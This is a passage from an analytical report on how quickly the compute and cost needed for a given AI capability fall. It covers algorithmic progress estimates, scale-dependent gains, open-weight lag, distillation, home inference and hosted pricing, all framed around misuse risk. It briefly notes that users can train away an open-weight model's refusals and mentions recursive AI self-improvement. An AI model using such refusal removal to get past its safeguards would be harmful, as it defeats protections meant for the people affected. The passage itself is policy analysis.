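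Developers can also focus on a whole type of task without aiming at any one test. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time that reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a coding test called WeirdML V2. In that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on.

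Zhang, Jin and colleagues found a similar unevenness in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). They gathered results for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks and estimated the best score that developers normally get from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of the six, these limits, when fitted to older models, still described newer ones well. The limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year on every task, the old limits should have failed on more of the benchmarks. A single yearly rate therefore probably averages over abilities that improve at very different speeds, and the rate for any one harmful use could be far from the average.

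Post-training can make these estimates too low or too high. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied only pre-training, so their estimate of 3 times a year leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length. For early reasoning models, that gain was roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, by one estimate. Scher's scores include such gains, but the compute figures mostly cover pre-training. Scher argues that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of these models, but acknowledges that Grok 4 was an exception. Developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to correct the estimates properly.

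Reasoning models also use more compute each time someone runs them. A developer can reduce training compute by shifting some of the work to inference, and the whole reduction counts as progress in a rate based on training FLOP. The extra inference compute matters less to someone who needs one good answer than to someone who wants a million messages.

### How much of it is better data

Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 study, doubts that "algorithmic progress" comes mainly from engineers inventing better ways to train. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency grew 10 times a year, the two models should differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million. Their designs differ in several ways, but hardly by enough to explain so large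 a gap.

Better data could explain a good part of the efficiency gains. A model that learns more from each token needs fewer tokens and less compute. Early developers trained on web pages with little selection. Developers now filter out poor text, choose the mixture of subjects, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate more. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and that Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion. Companies would be unlikely to pay so much if the data made no difference.

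In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) tries to break down the fall in cost between GPT-2 and Karpathy's model, which matched it for about one six-hundredth of the original cost. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, improvements to the learning method for 5, software that uses the chips more fully for 2.5, and better data for 8. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Karpathy's model on a carefully selected collection of educational text. The four factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses, and Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models.

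Only the method and the data reduce the number of FLOP. In Byrnes's breakdown, together they reduce it by a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year, and data contributes the larger share. That rate is close to the one Hernandez and Brown found for images, and much slower than recent estimates for language models.

Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, uses them less fully because they are harder to connect, and then hires engineers who restore the old level of use. The engineers' gain is already counted in the company's increase in compute. Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting inflates the 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of efficiency gains of 4 times a year.

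When a model is trained on data from a stronger model, its FLOP count also normally leaves out the compute used to train the stronger one. For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled when making their main estimate. Scher thinks this is a mistake for estimating how fast others catch up, since followers will have the stronger model to learn from. Scher has the better argument about catch-up progress. But the saving exists only because somebody has already done the larger training run, so it is a poor guide to how much compute anyone would need to reach a new level. Including distilled models lowered the estimate only from 6 times a year to 5.

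Ho doubts that data explains all of the progress, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress. Another possible explanation is that a few older inventions save more compute as training runs get bigger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related criticism that the standard equations assume gains are the same at every scale.

### The current range

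Ho's essay gives the most useful overall estimate, which is that efficiency improves about 10 times a year, counting both pre-training and post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still believes the rate is several times a year, because different methods and comparisons of individual models support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a standard knowledge test, which implies an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

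The table applies the main estimates to the worked example, again with hardware price-performance doubling every two years.

| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until $100 million becomes $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 5.2 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3× (1.5–64×) | 3.2 |
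| Ho, Denain and colleagues, equation | Language models to 2025 | 6× (1–50×) | 2.2 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison | Language models to 2025 | 10× (2–400×) | 1.7 |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025, with gains from post-training | 16–60× | 1.0–1.5 |
| Ho, overall judgement | Language models, all training | 10× (2–50×) | 1.7 (1.1–4.4) |

Some of the ranges in brackets are confidence intervals, one is the spread between score levels, and Ho's is a personal judgement. A government estimating how long it has can reasonably plan for one to four and a half years. Planning around the older figure of 3 times a year alone would be unwise, because it covers nothing after 2023 and leaves out post-training.

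Later publications mostly reuse these measurements. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) uses 3 times a year as a cautious figure, while *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites a range of 3 to 60. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) draws on older training studies and on the falling price of using models. After adjustment for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year for open-weight models. That agrees well with the older training estimates, but it measures the cost of running a model, which can fall without a matching change in training cost. Epoch AI's list of its work, *AI software progress*, has no title since February 2026 that announces a new overall rate.

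There is newer evidence that the pace has changed. Between August and October 2026, the evaluation group METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

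The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR measured the progress of one leading company, and followers may not have sped up as much. If they have, the waits would be much shorter, because doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly factor. A gain of 3 times a year would become 9 times, and the $100 million capability would cost $1 million after 1.8 years instead of 3.2.

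## Whether small developers gain as much as large ones

The usual estimates treat algorithmic progress as one yearly factor, the same for a student with a single chip as for OpenAI. If better methods help big training runs more than small ones, someone on a small budget will wait longer to reach a given capability than those estimates suggest. There is now decent evidence that the biggest improvements of the past decade favoured big runs, though that evidence comes from very small experiments.

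Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the main test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Several of them also modelled the race between frontier and "meek" developers. They tried to account for an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They revised the paper in November 2026, changing some of the numbers.

### Parallel lines and spreading lines

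The compute-equivalent gain measures how many times less compute a new training method needs to match an old one. If a model trained with an old method A on C operations performs as well as one trained with a new method A′ on C/f(C) operations, the gain from switching is f(C). For example, if A needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and A′ needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3.

The notation allows the gain to depend on C. On a graph with training compute along the bottom, in tenfold steps, and performance up the side, each method is a rising line, and the gain is the horizontal distance between two lines. If the lines are parallel, the gain is the same at every scale, and the improvement is called scale-invariant. A method that lets a student use a third of the compute does the same for OpenAI. If the new method's line is steeper, the lines start close together and spread apart as compute grows. The improvement is then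 scale-dependent, and the student may save very little compute while OpenAI saves a lot.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that better techniques improve performance by the same amount at every level of compute. The main equation that Ho, Denain and colleagues used makes this assumption. They acknowledge that better techniques might instead raise k, the benefit of extra compute, but they left that possibility for future work.

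### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, in which they undid one improvement at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models. It lets a model relate each word in a passage directly to the others.

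Each improvement was fairly small. Moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a sensible range gave a 1.87-fold gain. A better optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, gave 1.67, and a better way to represent word order gave 1.44. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes made since 2017 gives 3.55, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33. Testing the changes one at a time made each look more important than it was. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T.

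They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running memory of it. At this scale, all the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain (6.3-fold in the first version). They estimate from other people's work that inventions they didn't test add less than another factor of 10. The total gain would therefore be less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

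The missing progress appeared when they varied the scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted this curve to the best results at each level of compute:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the error at predicting text, 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can avoid, and α is the slope on the graph. It came out at 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for a Transformer with the 2017 parts and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers therefore have nearly parallel lines, while the LSTM's is clearly shallower. Setting the errors equal gives the gain from switching:

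f(C) = constant × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093)

With these slopes, the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments, it rose from below 10 at the easier error target to 26 at a harder one.

### Two changes that account for most of the gain

Another scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into parameters. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change using the Chinchilla equation, which they assumed was correct, rather than training models to measure it. By their formula, the older advice wastes very little compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at 10²³ FLOP a developer who follows it needs about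 seven times as much compute as necessary.

The full reconstruction, extended to the largest training runs of 2023, gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012, down from 6,930 in the first version. The move to Transformers and the rebalancing account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the sensible scale for dividing up gains that multiply. Those two changes improved efficiency by a factor of about 1,270, and everything else in the reconstruction by about 2.6.

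The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain. They suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small inventions could account for the difference.

### What this means on a small budget

A scale-invariant improvement leaves the ratio between a company's effective compute and a hobbyist's unchanged. The move from LSTMs to Transformers improved performance much more for the company. If the fitted lines hold at every scale, then after both had switched, a company with 10,000 times the hobbyist's compute had the advantage that 360,000 times as much would have given it with LSTMs (10,000 raised to the power 0.093/0.067).

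Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates the difference over time, using the paper's first-version figures. Between 2017 and 2025, a developer who kept up with the largest training runs would have gained a factor of 21,400, or about 3.5 times a year. One who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have gained a factor of 155, or about 1.9 times a year. At that slower rate, the cost of the $100 million capability in the worked example takes 4.7 years to fall to $1 million, compared with 3.2 years at the standard rate of 3 times a year.

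However, 10¹⁸ FLOP is a tiny run that one H100 chip can finish in less than an hour. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes a 2021 price of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and even at that price, $10,000 buys 10²¹ FLOP and $1 million buys 10²³. People with that much to spend get a good part of the large-scale gain, so the slowdown should be milder for them.

Developers trying to catch up face a bigger problem, because switching to Transformers yields its gain only once. Today's leading models already use Transformers and balance parameters against data, so a follower who does the same saves nothing relative to them. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters by imagining a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The gain grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers,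 which implies no progress over time.

Yet the studies of catch-up progress, which mostly compared recent Transformers with one another, found that the compute needed fell 6-fold to 60-fold a year. Neither of the two big changes can explain that. The most likely causes are better data, better post-training and learning from stronger models, none of which the ablations covered.

### Five orders of magnitude

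The experiments were very small, with final runs that took three days on eight of Nvidia's older V100 chips. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho notes that the Transformers used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTMs less than 10¹⁷, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. The slopes could easily change over that range.

Small errors in the slopes also have a large effect over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the general finding is much more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

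The comparison might also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs. Turning off one standard setting cut a small LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a more thorough search for good settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope.

The reconstruction comes close to 22,000, but this supports it only weakly because that number is very uncertain. It comes from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, and Whitfill showed that differences between developers could have biased the study's result in either direction. If the true gain was much smaller, less of it is left to attribute to scale.

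Other experiments support the basic idea. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted improvements into those that need a lot of compute and those that don't, then tried both on a small model. The compute-dependent improvements did nothing or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale tested. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, over ordinary Transformers grows with compute. It predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues had counted this design as a constant gain of at most twofold, so they may have understated how much it benefits large developers.

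### Improvements that help small runs more

Other improvements help small models more than large ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared newer optimisers with the standard one. The newer ones helped most on a model with 130 million parameters, and the advantage of two of the best shrank to a factor of 1.1 as models got bigger. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the training data at all, because large models learn something even from poor text. Small models have less capacity, so they gain more from carefully selected text.

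Better data may be the best source of progress for small developers. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that combined published training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better methods gave 3.7. The essay suggests that the data gains may be smaller for large models, and that much of the work on methods kept very large runs from breaking down, which doesn't help developers who never attempt such runs.

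In that experiment, training became only 1.57 times as efficient each year, even with both kinds of improvement. At that rate, the wait in the worked example would be 5.8 years. The experiment used easy multiple-choice questions and left out post-training and text written by other models, so it probably misses some of what a small developer could use today.

There is also evidence of faster progress on small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Training time also falls when software makes fuller use of a chip, so this doesn't directly measure the fall in FLOP, but GPT-2 is small by current standards and the result still points to substantial progress at that scale. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute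 as small developers did, and the Microsoft models they studied included some very efficient small ones. They list the use of stronger "teacher" models as one possible reason for such advantages. Ho cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what can be done with synthetic data, which is training text written by other models, so part of the saving again depends on someone else's larger training run.

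Post-training is the hardest part to judge. Reinforcement learning can only reward a model for succeeding if it sometimes succeeds, and Forethought cites work in which small models stopped improving much sooner than large ones. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. This suggests another advantage for large developers, but nobody has measured how it varies with compute.

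### What follows if scale matters

Forethought concludes that a hard limit on the size of training runs would hold up better than people had thought. Some people who propose such a limit also want to restrict research into algorithms, because they expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold every year. If much of that fall came from bigger runs, a limit on size would slow it, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

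Governments would also struggle to hold back algorithms while letting training runs grow, because a good scale-dependent method is hard to miss at a large enough scale. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a clumsy version would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. Delay could also make the eventual discovery more abrupt, since a method that gives a 3-fold gain now might give a 100-fold gain on the larger runs of a few years later.

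Both conclusions assume that future improvements will resemble the Transformer. Ho has good reason to doubt this, because models got much better over a year in which training compute hardly grew, and better data explains that more easily than scale does. A limit on training runs wouldn't stop people from improving their data.

The same disagreement affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own methods faster and faster without more hardware. Ho now considers this less likely, because methods that only help in larger runs would leave the systems short of compute. Forethought thinks the finding could support either side. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people believed, but larger runs in the future may allow improvements that nobody can find today.

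For misuse, the finding implies that access is delayed but not prevented. Fogelson and colleagues considered scale-dependent progress in their model and concluded that it has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's budget, so small developers still catch up eventually on any measure with an upper limit. Even if small developers gained nothing from better algorithms, hardware that doubles in price-performance every two years would cut the cost of the $100 million capability to $1 million in about 13 years.

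All of this applies to people who train their own model from scratch. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets everything its developer gained from training at large scale, because those gains are already in the weights. They can also apply reinforcement learning to a model that is already good enough to benefit from it. Someone who trains a small model on a large one's outputs gets part of the advantage without paying for a large run. If anything, scale-dependent progress makes copying more attractive, because it widens the gap between what a small developer can build alone and what it can take from others.

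## How capability reaches people who train nothing

Most people who misuse AI will never train a model from scratch. They can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it for a particular job, run a small one at home, or pay a company to run one for them. Somebody else has already paid for the pre-training, so cheaper training runs help these users only indirectly. How soon good models become available and how much they cost to use matter more to them.

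### Downloading the weights

An open-weight model is usually free to download because its developer has already paid to train it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need roughly four million hours to do that much computation. At $3 an hour, the final training run alone would cost about $12 million.

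Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about eleven times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores 148 to its 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Some of the companies that catch up with so little compute then give their models away.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control of them for good. It can't guarantee that people will install a corrected version, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and users can train away the model's refusals.

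### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI has twice measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models on its index. In October 2025, it took the scores that the best models had reached since January 2023 and counted the months until an open-weight model caught up. The average was 3.5 months, which it reported as about three, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. In May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available on each day of the year and looked for the last date when the best model overall had not been significantly better. The average was four months. The procedures differ, so the two figures are only weak evidence that the lag is growing.

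Both procedures favor open models, and a lag of six or seven months seems a fairer reading of the data than four. In the May version, an open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in just 5% of the resampled versions of the data, so noisier scores produce a shorter lag. When Epoch AI required the open model's score simply to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Measured in points, open models trailed by 8, and the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals nearly seven months of progress.

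Makers of open models seem to tune more for benchmarks than makers of closed ones, which probably hides some of the remaining lag. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared the lag on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are mostly unpublished. It measured the lag as the number of months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score level. Open models were 4–6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the private ones.

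The gap measured on private tests could be an overestimate. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes has faults that lower the scores, and closed developers have had some access to a few of the "private" tests. But the gap on ordinary work may be even longer, because the large closed developers have more paying customers and learn from how those customers use their models.

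In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that open models are matching closed ones sooner than they used to. They chose a leading closed model from the start of each era and measured how long open models took to match it. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and between 4.8 and 6 months to match the first models that worked reliably as agents. These figures depend on a few models and tests that they selected by judgement. They also report that the open model Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but that their own staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better product and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

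All these measurements start when a closed model is released, but its developer has had it for longer. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and the equivalent delay for Fable 5 was about 114 days. Some models are never released. The delay before release is part of the critical period. Adding about four months to the 8–10 months from the private tests gives roughly a year between when a capability first appears inside a company and when anyone can download a free version.

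The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag at about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and 6–7 months for cyber capabilities.

### Learning from a stronger model

Followers keep up partly through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). In an early and much-cited example, Sanh, Debut and colleagues used distillation to make a smaller copy of BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words (*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, 2019).

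They began by showing the teacher a sentence with a word hidden. For "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gave high probabilities to "day" and "life", and small ones to a long list of words that included "future" and "story". An ordinary training example contains only the correct word. The student gets the teacher's probability for every word, and so also learns which wrong answers are nearly right. The student then makes its own prediction, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the mismatch

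L = −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and sᵢ is the student's. Before comparing the two, the researchers smoothed both sets of probabilities to make the smaller ones count for more. They repeated this across a large body of text and mixed in ordinary training on the correct words.

DistilBERT, a model distilled from BERT, had 40% fewer parameters, ran 60% faster and kept 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tests. Training it took about 90 hours on eight V100 chips. A 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind gives this as 3% of the compute used to train BERT. However, Sanh and colleagues, who built DistilBERT, compared its training with that of RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained version of BERT that needed 1,024 V100s for a day. They gave no training figure for BERT, so the saving in compute compared with BERT was probably smaller.

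They also had full access to the teacher. They built the student from every second layer of BERT, and starting from random weights instead lowered the score by 3.7 points. Leaving out the teacher's probabilities lowered it by 3.0 points. Losing either kind of access therefore lowered the score by more than the 2.5 points that separated DistilBERT from BERT.

Companies don't give customers the information needed to match a commercial model's probabilities, as Nathan Lambert explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* People who distil these models today therefore usually send them many prompts, collect the written answers and train their own model to predict that text.

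Distilling a model takes a tiny fraction of the compute already used to train the models involved. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. By the usual rule of thumb, generating that text with R1 takes about 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training a student with 14 billion parameters on it takes about 3.4 × 10²⁰. DeepSeek had already used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on R1, and Alibaba had used 1.6 × 10²⁴ to pre-train the student, Qwen2.5-14B. Distillation adds roughly one part in nine thousand to the two companies' combined total.

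The results get worse as the student gets smaller:

| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
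| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but just over a third on AIME. A benchmark that is easy for the teacher can therefore make distillation look more effective than it is.

### How much distillation helps followers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nearly all the exchanges went to MiniMax and Moonshot. Lambert estimates that those two got 150–400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve their post-training. By comparison, a fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, had 20 billion. The third company, DeepSeek, got only about 150,000 exchanges, too few to make much difference.

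Nobody has measured how much further behind these companies would be without distillation. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that it cuts the compute followers need by a factor of several across a broad range of abilities, but probably not by a factor of ten. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined, so distillation probably doesn't make up for the whole difference. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, a threefold saving equals almost six months of progress, about as long as the open-weight lag. Followers who couldn't distill closed models could probably recover part of that time by learning from open ones.

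The benefit of distillation will probably shrink. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes distillation as most useful at the start of post-training, for example when a developer moves into a new subject and needs good worked answers. After that, a model improves mainly through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. This later stage now accounts for more of the final performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation helps but is far from the main reason for Chinese companies' progress.

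The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to use the most capable models as teachers, and that smaller ones often work better. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation helped in most of its tests, but where it didn't, a stronger teacher gave no consistent advantage. A company that withholds its best model may therefore slow its followers less than it hopes.

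### Adjusting a model for one job

Distillation is more powerful when the user cares about only one task. Fine-tuning a downloaded model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in a few hours. By Epoch AI's estimate, Alibaba used nearly 400,000 times as much compute to train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model of that size.

*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) used Qwen3-8B to predict which parts of a document readers pay attention to. Combining the scores of five commercial models had given the best results. After fine-tuning on the five models' scores, the small model kept 90% of the combination's advantage and did about as well as the best single commercial model. It costs a few hundred dollars to run on a million documents.

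That was a narrow task, and the gains are smaller on harder ones. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on worked solutions from commercial models. Its score on school-level maths problems rose from under 1% to 52–55%, compared with 3% when it was trained on only questions and final answers. On competition problems, it scored 12–16% with worked solutions and 11% with final answers alone. The starting scores were so low that some of the gain probably came from learning the expected answer format.

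### Running a model at home

Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16, so the model needs about a quarter of the memory. The answers usually get slightly worse, and they degrade further with more extreme compression.

In August 2025, Epoch AI calculated how large a model would fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500. Of the card's just under 30 gibibytes of usable memory, about 6.6 go to keeping track of the text so far and 2 to other software. The remaining 21 or so gibibytes can hold around 40 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each. Low-compute models, those with under about 30 billion parameters, fit easily.

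The best models that a home user could run on such a card matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to each group and measured the average distance between them. The lag was 6.3 to 7.4 months on three measures based on standard tests, but 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote on which model gave the better answer. Small models are especially likely to be tuned for benchmarks, so the figure from human voters may better reflect ordinary use. Reasoning models need more memory for their long answers. Text of 20,000 tokens takes up about 15 gibibytes, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

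Epoch AI's list of findings to October 2026 has no newer estimate of this lag, but home models have clearly kept improving. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, tracked the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47. The laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes, so the improvement came from better models and tighter compression. That is four times the memory of the gaming card, though, and the article doesn't measure how far these models trail the frontier.

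The largest open models are still too large to run at home. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 540 gigabytes even at 4 bits, as much memory as 17 of the gaming cards have. Most people who want a model of that size rent it.

### Paying a company to run it

Customers of a hosted model need no hardware of their own and pay per token. Unlike a developer selling access to its own model, a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model has no training cost to recover, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. One such host, Fireworks, already processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

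Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast prices fall for a given level of performance. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the cheapest price on offer at the time, which gave the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

where t is the date in years, so that the cost of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. Between April 2024 and November 2025 it fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA and 11.7-fold on AIME. Earlier work had found declines of up to 1,000-fold, but it priced individual tokens, and newer models use many more of them to answer a question.

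Better algorithms account for only part of this. To separate out competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models alone, since any company can host one and large profit margins are unlikely to last. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware, a factor of 1.43, and attributed the rest to algorithms:

| Test | Total yearly fall in price | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition |
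|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 5.3× | 3.2× | 1.43× | 1.15× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 3.3× | 1.43× | 2.5× |

The three factors multiply to the total. The algorithmic figure is what remains after dividing the total by the other two, so it includes better data and distillation. It is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming work, the data were too sparse to show whether prices had fallen.

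These rates apply to a buyer who keeps switching to the best deal. Across all open-weight models, including those that were poor value, the price of a given GPQA score did not clearly fall. Prices also fell much faster for the most capable models, at 31-fold a year, than for the least capable, at 1.7-fold. If misuse follows the same pattern, simple text generation, which is already cheap, will get cheaper slowly, while tasks that have only just become possible will get cheaper very quickly.

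Meanwhile, using the best model available is getting more expensive. The cost of a record score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the newest models are bigger and reason for longer. Users who are happy with last year's performance, however, can get it for a fifth or a tenth of the price.

### Which routes depend most on better algorithms

Running a model at home depends most on algorithmic efficiency. A home computer's memory is fixed, so the user gets a better model only when someone fits more capability into the same amount of memory.

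People who train no models can also get capability through cheap hosted access. Algorithmic progress accounted for about 70% of the fall in the price of reaching a given score on GPQA and a little under half on AIME, measured on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress stopped, better chips and competition would still lower prices, but more slowly.

Fine-tuning depends less on algorithmic efficiency. The extra training is already so cheap that making it ten times cheaper would change very little, and the quality of the result comes mostly from the downloaded model and its teacher model.

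Of the ways capability reaches people who train nothing, downloading full-size weights depends least on algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency affects how many companies can afford to train a strong model, but only one of them has to release its weights. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B, about eleven times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later and scored higher. Despite this inefficiency, Llama was on par with the best closed model for a few weeks in 2024, and anyone could download it.

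## What deepfake, voice fraud and disinformation campaigns need, and what limits them

Someone with a good gaming graphics card, or a few dollars to spend on a hosted model, can now use AI that would have been among the world's best about a year ago. This makes fake images, cloned voices and automated propaganda cheap to produce. But cheaper computing leads to more harm only if its cost was holding people back, and for most of these harms it wasn't. The clearest exceptions are realistic video and live conversation, which nobody could automate until a company had trained a good enough model.

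### What four campaigns would take

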